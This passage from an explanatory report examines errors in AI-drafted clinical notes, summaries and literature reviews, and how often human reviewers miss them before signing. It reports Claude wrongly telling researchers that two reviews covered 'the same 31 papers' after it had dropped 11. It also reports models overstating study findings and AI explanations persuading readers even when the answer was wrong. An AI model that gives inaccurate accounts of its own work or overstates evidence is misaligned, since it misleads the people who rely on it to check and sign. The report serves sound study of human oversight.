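| Share of errors judged major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. The transcripts have nearly four times as many sentences, including small talk that no note should contain. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as unsupported statements.

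Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations in these notes. A patient whose doctor signed one of the notes unread was therefore over three times as likely to be affected by a major omission as by a major hallucination. The paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm because a larger share of them were major, which is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission.

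Of the 191 unsupported statements, 82 were fabrications and 56 were denials of something mentioned in the consultation. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. Major unsupported statements were most common in the plan, the part of the note that colleagues and the patient use to know what to do next.

The procedures behind these averages produced very different results. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Those 25 notes contained 54 unsupported statements, more than a quarter of the total, and 47 major omissions. In another series, the researchers added detailed writing rules, such as recording whether the patient has drug allergies and keeping all quantities. Major omissions fell from 61 to none over the series. Such rules can only protect information that someone thought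 to ask for. The researchers also refined them on the same consultations they used to test them, so results might be worse on new consultations.

All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has a product that writes such notes, so independent replication would be desirable. Their comparison with human work is still useful, because a doctor who rejects AI notes for their errors would be left with notes that also contain errors. An earlier study they cite found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by clinicians. When the researchers' own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, these had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's notes and fewer omissions.

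### From sentences to documents

An error rate of 1.47% sounds low, but nobody signs a single sentence. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the chance that a document of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each sentence in a 40-sentence document independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that the document contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%.

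Errors are probably not independent, though. The model writes each sentence in light of the ones before it, so a wrong drug in the patient's history may turn up again in the plan, and a bad recording can spoil a whole page. Clustering leaves the average at 0.4 errors per document but concentrates them in fewer documents:

- If errors always came in blocks of four sentences, about 10% of documents would contain one.
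- If every document were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the figure would be 1%.
- If no document ever had more than one error, it would be 40%, the highest possible.

The 33% figure is near the top of the range, and the true figure is likely to be lower. The GPT-4 notes averaged 29 sentences, so if unsupported statements occurred independently of one another, 35% of the notes would contain at least one. A separate calculation for the experiment with 54 unsupported statements gives about 31%, and the figure would be lower still if those statements were clustered in particular notes.

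If errors cluster, a signer who finds one mistake has good reason to go back and read the whole record, because the other sentences are more likely to be wrong too. One mistake is no evidence about the other sentences if errors are independent.

The average number of errors per document can be calculated without assuming that errors are independent, and it may be the more useful figure for someone planning a day's work. One of the two experiments that Asgari and colleagues consider their best had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. At that rate, a doctor who signed 20 notes a day would face a major unsupported statement on most days and about eight major omissions every day. The per-sentence rate would be a poor target for a vendor, who could halve it by doubling the length of each note with harmless, correct sentences.

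### Wider claims than the source

A model can also keep the right facts but overstate them. Doctors now use chatbots to summarise medical research, where the exact scope of a finding often decides whether it applies to a patient. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles.

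The researchers looked for three ways a summary can overgeneralize a result: dropping the quantity or group it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One original paper concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on specified treatments or none. It also concluded that the drug had no effect on body mass index. One model's summary said that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

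Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

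Asking for accuracy made three of the four models more likely to draw broad conclusions, and roughly doubled the odds of one across the models tested this way. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They suspect that models' general tendency to draw broad conclusions comes partly from training in which people rate their answers, since raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were.

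For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries by specialists from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

These figures probably overstate how often a reader would be misled. A change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as widening, but few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. The study also compared the summaries only with the original text and did not assess whether other evidence might justify the broader claims, though a signer who asked for a summary of one trial still needs to know what that trial found.

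The newest models in the study were current in March 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. The older rates may not hold for the replacements, especially since models released at about the same time differed so much. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers some evidence that the tendency has continued. Language models rated general, unquantified scientific claims more highly than laypeople and experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not. These findings are about preferences, so they don't show how often the models' summaries overstate a result.

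*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites several studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and the models' summaries contained fewer hallucinations. Some researchers therefore consider the problem largely solved. The paper disputes that conclusion, partly because many comparisons use another language model as the judge, which may favour text like its own. Preference is also a weak test for a professional who has to sign. The two-sentence summary of weld 114 is clear and accurate in every detail, and a reader who had not seen the note might well prefer it to a longer one that mentioned the lost contact.

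### Eleven missing papers

Omissions are harder to notice when a summary covers many documents. For *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) collected 280 papers on a subject they knew well, how food systems become more sustainable. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a review of about 1,500 words from the 31 papers they considered most relevant.

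The draft read well, but it left out 11 of the 31 papers with no sign that anything was missing. One of the researchers spent eight hours finding the gaps and working the missing papers in, longer than it would normally take to draft a review from existing notes. These and the researchers' other additions more than doubled the review's length. The researchers suspect that the papers were too much text for the model to process at once. The word limit probably also contributed, since it allowed fewer than 50 words per paper.

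The researchers later gave Claude their edited version and asked it to compare the two. It replied that both reviews covered "the same 31 papers". Anyone relying on that answer to check for omissions would have concluded that there were none.

The draft also had a subtler fault in how it used a Dutch study. It correctly reported that nature conservation brought in less than 10% of income for 81% of participating farms, but used this to question whether markets could support sustainable farming. The study gave these figures while discussing how essential subsidies had been. A reader who checked the numbers would have found them accurate and might have missed the change of argument.

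Claude also picked its own 31 papers from the 280, and only six matched the researchers' choices. In its review of those 31 papers, Claude called for future research on power and on the experience of poorer countries, but the researchers' selection showed that much of this research had already been done. The review therefore gave a false impression of the field, and checking it against its own 31 papers would not have revealed the problem.

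This evidence comes from one team, one subject and a handful of drafts, so it can't establish a general rate. Other papers reached similar conclusions. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) identifies the omission of influential studies as a significant problem in AI-written reviews. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three tools against a published review of 102 articles and concluded that they could help with a review but could not yet write one alone.

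### Ontario's test of AI scribes

Doctors already sign AI-written notes in large numbers. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

Supply Ontario had given every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 of the approved systems made errors:

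- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes contained statements such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed the matter.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These are counts of vendors, so the second figure does not mean that 60% of notes had the wrong drug. For the mental-health details, six vendors had two faulty notes each and eleven had one, which makes 23 faulty notes out of 40. Two recordings are a very small sample, and both contained the kind of detail that the systems tended to miss. On the other hand, the vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They attested that they had not edited them, but they could have run each recording several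 times and submitted the best result.

The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum thresholds in future but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. Doctors who use AI scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the most significant finding was how far the agency had relied on vendors' own unverified reports.

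The province's government played down the errors. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said they had occurred while officials were assessing the scribes, not while doctors were using them, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the systems that made the errors passed the assessment. The legal site Mondaq reported that spokespeople for his ministry and the Ministry of Health said doctors must review the notes and no harm had been reported among patients of the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes. Will Falk, a health-policy specialist also quoted by Mondaq, called the criticism ill-informed. He said the industry had known for years that scribes of that generation hallucinated, and every serious user assumed that a clinician would check the notes.

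A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that omissions, in particular, are harmless. If a note leaves out a patient's history of depression and a later doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug, nothing in the note will link the prescription to the omission.

The argument therefore depends on the doctors' review. The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors had guidelines for reviewing the notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. Supply Ontario said it would look into whether future contracts could require this. A confirmation would show that a doctor had approved the note, but not how many errors the doctor had caught. Unlike the engineer with the contractor's summary, the reviewing doctor was in the room, and may remember what the patient said about their mental health even if the note doesn't mention it. That memory is best on the same day, and a specialist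 who receives the note a month later has only the text.

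## How many errors professionals catch before signing a draft

Officials in Ontario answered criticism of the AI scribes by saying that doctors must review the notes. That review is a detection task, like reading a mammogram. The reviewer corrects some of the errors in a draft, and the rest remain in the signed document. The share that remains is the *miss rate*. If drafts average two errors and reviewers miss half of them, signed documents still average one error each, even when guidelines require review.

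### Why edit counts don't measure the miss rate

Edits are easy to measure because drafting software can log every change a reviewer makes, but they are an incomplete measure of how well the reviewer checked the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists message length and *edit distance* among the common measures in research on AI-drafted replies to patients. Edit distance is the amount of change needed to turn the draft into the version the doctor sent. Computing it requires only those two texts, not the patient's record, so it can't show whether either text is true.

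An edit may correct an error, reword a correct sentence, delete something true or add a new mistake. If *c* is the number of errors the reviewer corrects, *m* the number left in, and *o* the number of all other edits, then

edits = *c* + *o*, while miss rate = *m* / (*c* + *m*).

The edit count doesn't include *m* at all. Suppose two engineers each review the same batch of AI-drafted weld reports, which contains 20 errors.

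| | Errors corrected | Errors left in | Other edits | Total edits | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 4 | 16 | 36 | 40 | 80% |
| Second engineer | 16 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

The first engineer makes twice as many edits and misses four times as many errors.

A low edit count can mean either good drafts or careless review. NYU Langone Health in New York piloted AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A manager who saw only the edit log would have concluded that the AI summaries were better.

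Asking reviewers how many errors they find doesn't show how many they miss. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. This counts only the errors they noticed, so a doctor who missed every error would report none.

To measure the miss rate, an auditor needs the source (such as a recording of the consultation), the unedited draft and the signed version. The auditor checks the draft against the source to list every error, then looks for each of those errors in the signed version. The auditor also compares the signed version with the source to find any mistakes the reviewer added and any important facts the reviewer removed. An organisation that overwrites its drafts, or deletes the recordings once the doctor has signed, can't measure the miss rate afterwards.

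The source is essential because a deletion doesn't prove the deleted text was wrong. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses clinicians' edits to improve AI summaries of hospital stays, warns that many details found only in the AI's version are clinically valid. Edits can still show what kind of fault reviewers look for. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced part of an AI draft added hedging more often than they removed it. This suggests they noticed some overconfident statements, but it doesn't show how many they left in.

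Listing the errors in a draft is hard. One shortcut is to compare the draft with a clinician's note on the same consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 such notes against the transcripts, drawing on two collections that researchers often use as answer keys. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves things out on purpose, but an answer key with that many discrepancies can't reliably identify a reviewer's mistakes.

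Another shortcut is to have a second language model do the audit. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a judge on pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single planted error. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always rating the flawed note lower, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions or alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. They did better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions. A hospital that used a judge like this to audit its doctors would miss many of the omissions its doctors missed.

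Human auditors miss errors too, but two who work independently can estimate how many. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 20, including 15 that the first also found. The second auditor found half of the errors the first found, so probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total near 40. Together they found 35, leaving about five that neither saw. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as omissions may be.

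Researchers can avoid the problem by planting errors, since they then know what there is to find. But they also decide how obvious the errors are, as in the radiology experiments.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

In October 2026, researchers posted a randomised trial on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. In one group, doctors assembled the discharge document from standard templates. In the other, they reviewed a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

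The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, or 83%, which looks like careful checking. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error.

| | In the drafts | Removed or corrected | Left in | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 | 73% |

Overall, they missed 20 of these 44 errors. With so few errors of each kind, the miss rates are imprecise: the 95% intervals run from about 7% to 39% for additions and from 52% to 87% for abbreviations. The intervals don't overlap, though, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. (They treat each error as independent, and would be wider if a few doctors accounted for most of the misses.)

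The remaining errors seem to have done little damage. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records meant for physicians. This is reassuring about the typical record but is weaker evidence about rare harm. By the rule of thumb used for the accepted welds, finding none in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The trial mainly tested whether families understood the records' account of the visit, and the AI drafts made no measurable difference.

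### What reviewers notice

Other studies measured detection in different settings. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases, took an hour's break, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians AI summaries with the source documents and asked them to highlight important content missing from the summaries. The *CARE* results below come from the 38 reviews the clinicians did without further help.

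This report draws on two more studies only through other writers' accounts. Fox and colleagues cite the results of Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters.

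| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors discharging a child (Yesil) | Unsupported additions | 82% |
| The same doctors | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
| Emergency physicians (Song and colleagues) | One invented treatment | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Clinicians told to look for omissions (Bedi and colleagues) | Important omissions | 50% |
| Physicians answering patients (Biro and colleagues) | Planted omissions and factual errors | About 25% to 33% |
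| Junior clinicians (Ashoo) | Hallucinations | 15.8% |

Reviewers were best at catching invented details about a case they already knew. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if the draft mentions a test that never happened. In Seoul, the AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and only the least experienced of the six physicians left them in. All six had written up the same patient by hand shortly before, which must have helped.

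The junior clinicians had no real patient to remember, and 13% of them found no hallucinations. They were also less experienced than most of the other reviewers, so their lack of first-hand knowledge may explain only part of the gap. Ashoo adds that they did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. If that holds more widely, an organisation can't assume that people who skim routine drafts will read carefully when the stakes are high. The results for AI-trained doctors in the *NEJM AI* trial suggest that training may not fix this.

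A wrongly expanded abbreviation gives the reviewer much less to object to. If the record reads "PT clear" and the draft reads that the weld "passed its pressure test", the engineer remembers that the weld passed a test, and the sentence looks like hundreds of others in weld reports. An engineer reading for general sense will agree with it, and will see the mistake only by comparing it with the record or asking which test it was. This explanation fits the paediatric results, but the trial recorded what doctors changed, not why they left the rest.

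Reviewers may miss even a claim they know to be false if it appears in a familiar format. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes. Two of the products had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. A doctor who took such a call would know that, but notes normally have an examination section, so its presence wouldn't prompt the doctor to read it closely. The audit examined unreviewed notes, so it can't show how many of these entries a doctor would have deleted.

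The physicians in the patient-message study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, even though omissions ought to be harder to catch because there is no sentence to object to. Fox and colleagues take this to mean that failing to notice omissions is a weakness of AI judges, not of review in general. One possible reason is that a doctor answering a patient's question already has an idea of what a good reply should contain and can notice a missing warning. An engineer reading a summary of weld 114 has no such expectation about whether the probe lost contact, so may not notice if the summary leaves it out.

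The 50% catch rate in Bedi's study is probably higher than in ordinary sign-off. The clinicians knew they were looking for omissions, had the source beside them and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. The physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to edit and finish a note, though their notes were much shorter.

The figure also depends on who decides what is important. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the omissions, and two clinicians who labelled a sample by hand did not always agree with it or with each other. Stanford University (2026) describes a trial in which an AI discharge summary said that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drug was a precaution for an unrelated condition. One physician thought the omission could cause moderate harm, while independent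 reviewers saw no risk. A doctor who signed that summary unchanged would have missed an important omission only by the first physician's standard.

### When review removes correct content

Reviewers can also make a good draft worse. In the Seoul study, three other emergency physicians rated the unedited drafts, the edited drafts and the handwritten notes without knowing which was which. A pilot trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), made the same comparison for eye patients and found the opposite.

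| | Unedited AI draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Seoul, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Seoul, conciseness (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Kyoto, discharge summaries overall (0 to 10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Kyoto, referral letters overall (0 to 10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

In Seoul, editing made the notes shorter and slightly less complete, which may have been a reasonable tradeoff, since the raters found the edited and unedited versions about equally useful. Editing also made the notes slightly less correct, which is harder to justify, but this result is less certain. The raters agreed only modestly on correctness, and they saw each AI draft six times, once for each physician, so they might have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first viewing of a case, the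 edited and unedited versions no longer differed significantly on completeness or correctness.

The Seoul team also found six drafts with omissions. Physicians had left out the same information in 21 of the 36 corresponding handwritten notes, and the researchers infer that these details mattered little. They may be right, but busy doctors also forget important details. The study doesn't report whether anyone restored the missing information when editing, so it shows how reviewers handled one invented detail but not how often they missed omissions.

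Draft quality could explain why editing helped in Kyoto and possibly hurt in Seoul. The Seoul model was trained on the hospital's own discharge notes, and its unedited drafts were better than the handwritten notes. The Kyoto tool used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates, and its drafts were worse than the doctors' handwritten notes.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong statements in any draft and wrongly deletes 2% of the right ones. In a draft of 100 statements with ten wrong, the reviewer fixes five and deletes about two correct ones. In a better draft with two wrong, the same reviewer fixes one and still deletes about two correct ones. If every statement matters equally, review does more harm than good once fewer than about four statements in 100 are wrong. In practice, some statements matter more, and correcting one wrong drug can outweigh losing many details.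 But an organisation that switches to a better model can't assume that its old review process still improves the documents.

Both studies were small and used test cases instead of live patients. In Kyoto, only eight doctors edited drafts, and a single expert rated each case. Starting from an AI draft did not clearly save those doctors time. Their referral letters took an estimated 53 seconds longer than ones written from scratch, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have put more work into checking.

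### Errors that reached the final version

Individual published cases can show where a review broke down, but they can't show how often reviewers miss errors. A case becomes public only when someone notices the mistake, and nobody counts the errors that stay hidden or the drafts that were fine. People also check for errors more closely in some fields than in others. Judges and opposing lawyers look up each other's citations, while few people outside a clinic compare a medical record with what happened.

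In July 2025, Fortune reported that a London patient without diabetes had been invited to diabetic eye screening. An AI tool had written a summary for the patient's medical record that included an invented diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and gave the hospital's address as Care Road, Health City. A National Health Service representative told Fortune that the staff member who reviewed the summary had spotted and corrected the mistake, but then got distracted and saved the original version. This review would have counted as a success in an experiment where reviewers only had to point out errors, even though the error remained in the saved record.

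In the insurance case *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), nobody checked the citations in a brief before filing it. One lawyer had used AI tools to prepare an outline, and colleagues at a second firm built the brief on it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The special master, whom a federal court in California had appointed to handle part of the case, wrote that the citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to look them up. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers filed a new version that removed those two but left other false material in. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

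Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in October 2025 to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000, the Associated Press reported. It had written a report for the government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The published version cited works that don't exist and quoted a passage that wasn't in the court judgment it cited. A corrected version disclosed the use of a language model, and the government said the recommendations had not changed. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm. He noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The reference would have looked ordinary to a reader who didn't know her work.

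## Whether explanations help a reviewer reject a wrong result

Chris Rudge recognised the false reference in the Deloitte report because he knew his colleague's work. A reviewer without that knowledge needs another reason to doubt a result, and the explanations many AI systems now give might provide one. In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. They have helped more when readers could use them to check the answer.

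### Five kinds of explanation

An explanation puts back some of what a condensed output leaves out. The table shows what each common kind of explanation might add to the output "Weld 114: accept".

| Kind | What the engineer would see | What it restores | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | The scan, with the areas that most affected the score in red | Where the software found its evidence | What the evidence means |
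| List of influential features | "Echo: weak. Seam: straight." | Which measurements affected the score most | Everything not on the list |
| Similar past cases | Scans of three earlier welds that passed | A comparison with known outcomes | Similar welds that turned out to be cracked |
| Written reasons | "The only flaw is within the depth limit." | An argument for the result | Whether the software used that argument |
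| Arguments for and against | The same sentence, plus "Nobody scanned half the seam." | Evidence against the result | How much weight each point deserves |

The gap in the third row comes from how the method usually works. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a version that retrieves similar images with the same label as the AI's prediction. If the AI wrongly calls a harmless mole a melanoma, the user sees it next to pictures of similar melanomas, but not of harmless moles that look just as similar.

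A list of features can mislead even when every item on it is true. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that picks a few features of a case to show a person. A *sophisticated* reader considers why the algorithm picked those features, while a *naive* one takes them at face value and makes a best guess about the rest. If the list for weld 114 doesn't mention how much of the seam the scan covered, a naive engineer will assume normal coverage.

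A designer can plan for naive readers. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, Guo and Spiess chose up to ten facts separately for each home, favouring surprising ones. This cut the loss from bad estimates by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. But their algorithm picks the facts that will best inform the reader, while an ordinary feature list shows what moved the software's score, which may not be what the engineer most needs to know.

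### Checking an answer and being persuaded by it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In one example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. This helps even if the AI is often wrong, because the person has to solve only the mazes where the drawn route crosses a wall.

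Showing the route through a maze helps real readers because finding a route takes much longer than following one. By Blackwell's theorem, it would not help an ideal reader, who could work out the route from the maze alone.

Suppose an AI reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and highlights a patch at the base of the right lung. The doctor sees a hazy area there, which could be pneumonia, fluid or collapsed tissue. The highlight shows which area influenced the AI's result, but it might look the same in all three cases, so the doctor still has to interpret the haze to find out whether the AI is right.

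The difference can be expressed in odds:

odds that the AI is right, given the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | AI right) / P(explanation | AI wrong).

An explanation can therefore help someone reject a wrong result only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. The table uses a hypothetical AI that is right in 90% of cases. The AI's persuasive explanations convince the reader 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Its checkable explanations pass the reader's check 95% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong.

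| | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 90% |
| The reader finds a persuasive explanation convincing | 90.5% |
| The reader finds a persuasive explanation unconvincing | 82% |
| A checkable explanation passes | 99.4% |
| A checkable explanation fails | 32% |

When an explanation is meant to persuade, a reviewer who finds it weak should usually still accept the result, because only a failed check is sufficient grounds to reject it.

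Whether an explanation lets a reader check an answer depends on the question as well as the format. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't confirm that a film review is favourable from highlighted praise, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

Highlights can expose a gross mistake. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because a wrong diagnosis often comes with a plausible explanation. The diagnosis might also be correct even if the highlight is wrong, so the doctor would have to read the scan from scratch and save no time.

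Some answers are harder to verify than their opposites. A drawn route can prove that a maze has a way through, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. "Weld 114: accept" is like the claim that a maze has no route, because it means that there is no serious crack anywhere along the seam. If the software had rejected the weld and marked one echo, the engineer could have gone straight to it. To confirm an acceptance, the engineer has to examine the whole scan. Explanations that point to one place are therefore least useful when the software has missed a crack, which is the error a signer has most reason to fear.

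To support their argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five cases, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24, the team did better only three times, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, which is easier than predicting the results. For some of the tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could have shown at the time whether the answer was right.

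### Mixed results from experiments

Fok and Weld's compilation includes a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which both co-authored. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not those answers were right. The human–AI teams did beat both the people and the AI working alone, but this was one of the cases in which showing the AI's confidence was enough to produce that gain without explanations.

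Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from a biased model. Explaining the predictions with highlighted images did not protect the clinicians from the model's errors. This fits the verifiability argument, because a clinician who noticed something odd in the highlights would still have had to work out the diagnosis unaided.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) obtained a better result with mazes. Their explanation, which highlighted a path, reduced over-reliance when it made checking easier. This suggests that people who accept wrong answers may sometimes have judged that checking wasn't worth the effort, rather than being gullible. If so, making checking easier will change their behaviour more than warning them to be careful.

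An explanation can also have opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without a list of the features behind each recommendation. Seeing the list was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But it also increased their trust in the AI's competence and led them to see the AI as more responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with more such cases. The study found no comparable effects on how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

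The shift in responsibility matters for anyone who signs, because the signer is still responsible for the result. An engineer who reads a list of features may feel that the software has already justified accepting weld 114. The participants in this experiment faced little personal risk, so the shift might be smaller among professionals.

Tentative evidence also favours highlighted images. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with highlights and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with highlights and 0.296 without. We would expect these results if highlights helped people tell right results from wrong ones, but the standard errors were large and the researchers called for a bigger study.

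### Medical students and misleading reasons

Language models have made written reasons easy to produce, and several recent experiments test how people respond to them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often used true premises to support a false conclusion, according to *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026), a news report based on an unedited early version of the paper.

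| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence by almost the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so their confidence was no longer useful for spotting mistakes.

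The students knew almost nothing they could use to check an explanation. Licensing questions typically have about five options, so guessing would score around 20%, and the students without explanations scored 21%. Because the trial tested readers who couldn't evaluate the reasons they were given, it doesn't show how an experienced doctor would respond.

Students who saw misleading explanations chose the wrong option those explanations promoted in about 64% of their answers (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If students were simply following whatever they read, those who saw correct explanations should have done very well, but they got only 23% right. Poor quality is an unlikely reason, since the commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the correct explanations as rigorously verified. Their conclusions may have been less plainly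 stated than those in the misleading explanations. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence that misleading explanations do harm is stronger than the evidence that correct ones don't help.

### Lay people and doctors

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested four displays on 623 lay people, who judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. The table shows how much the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

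| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
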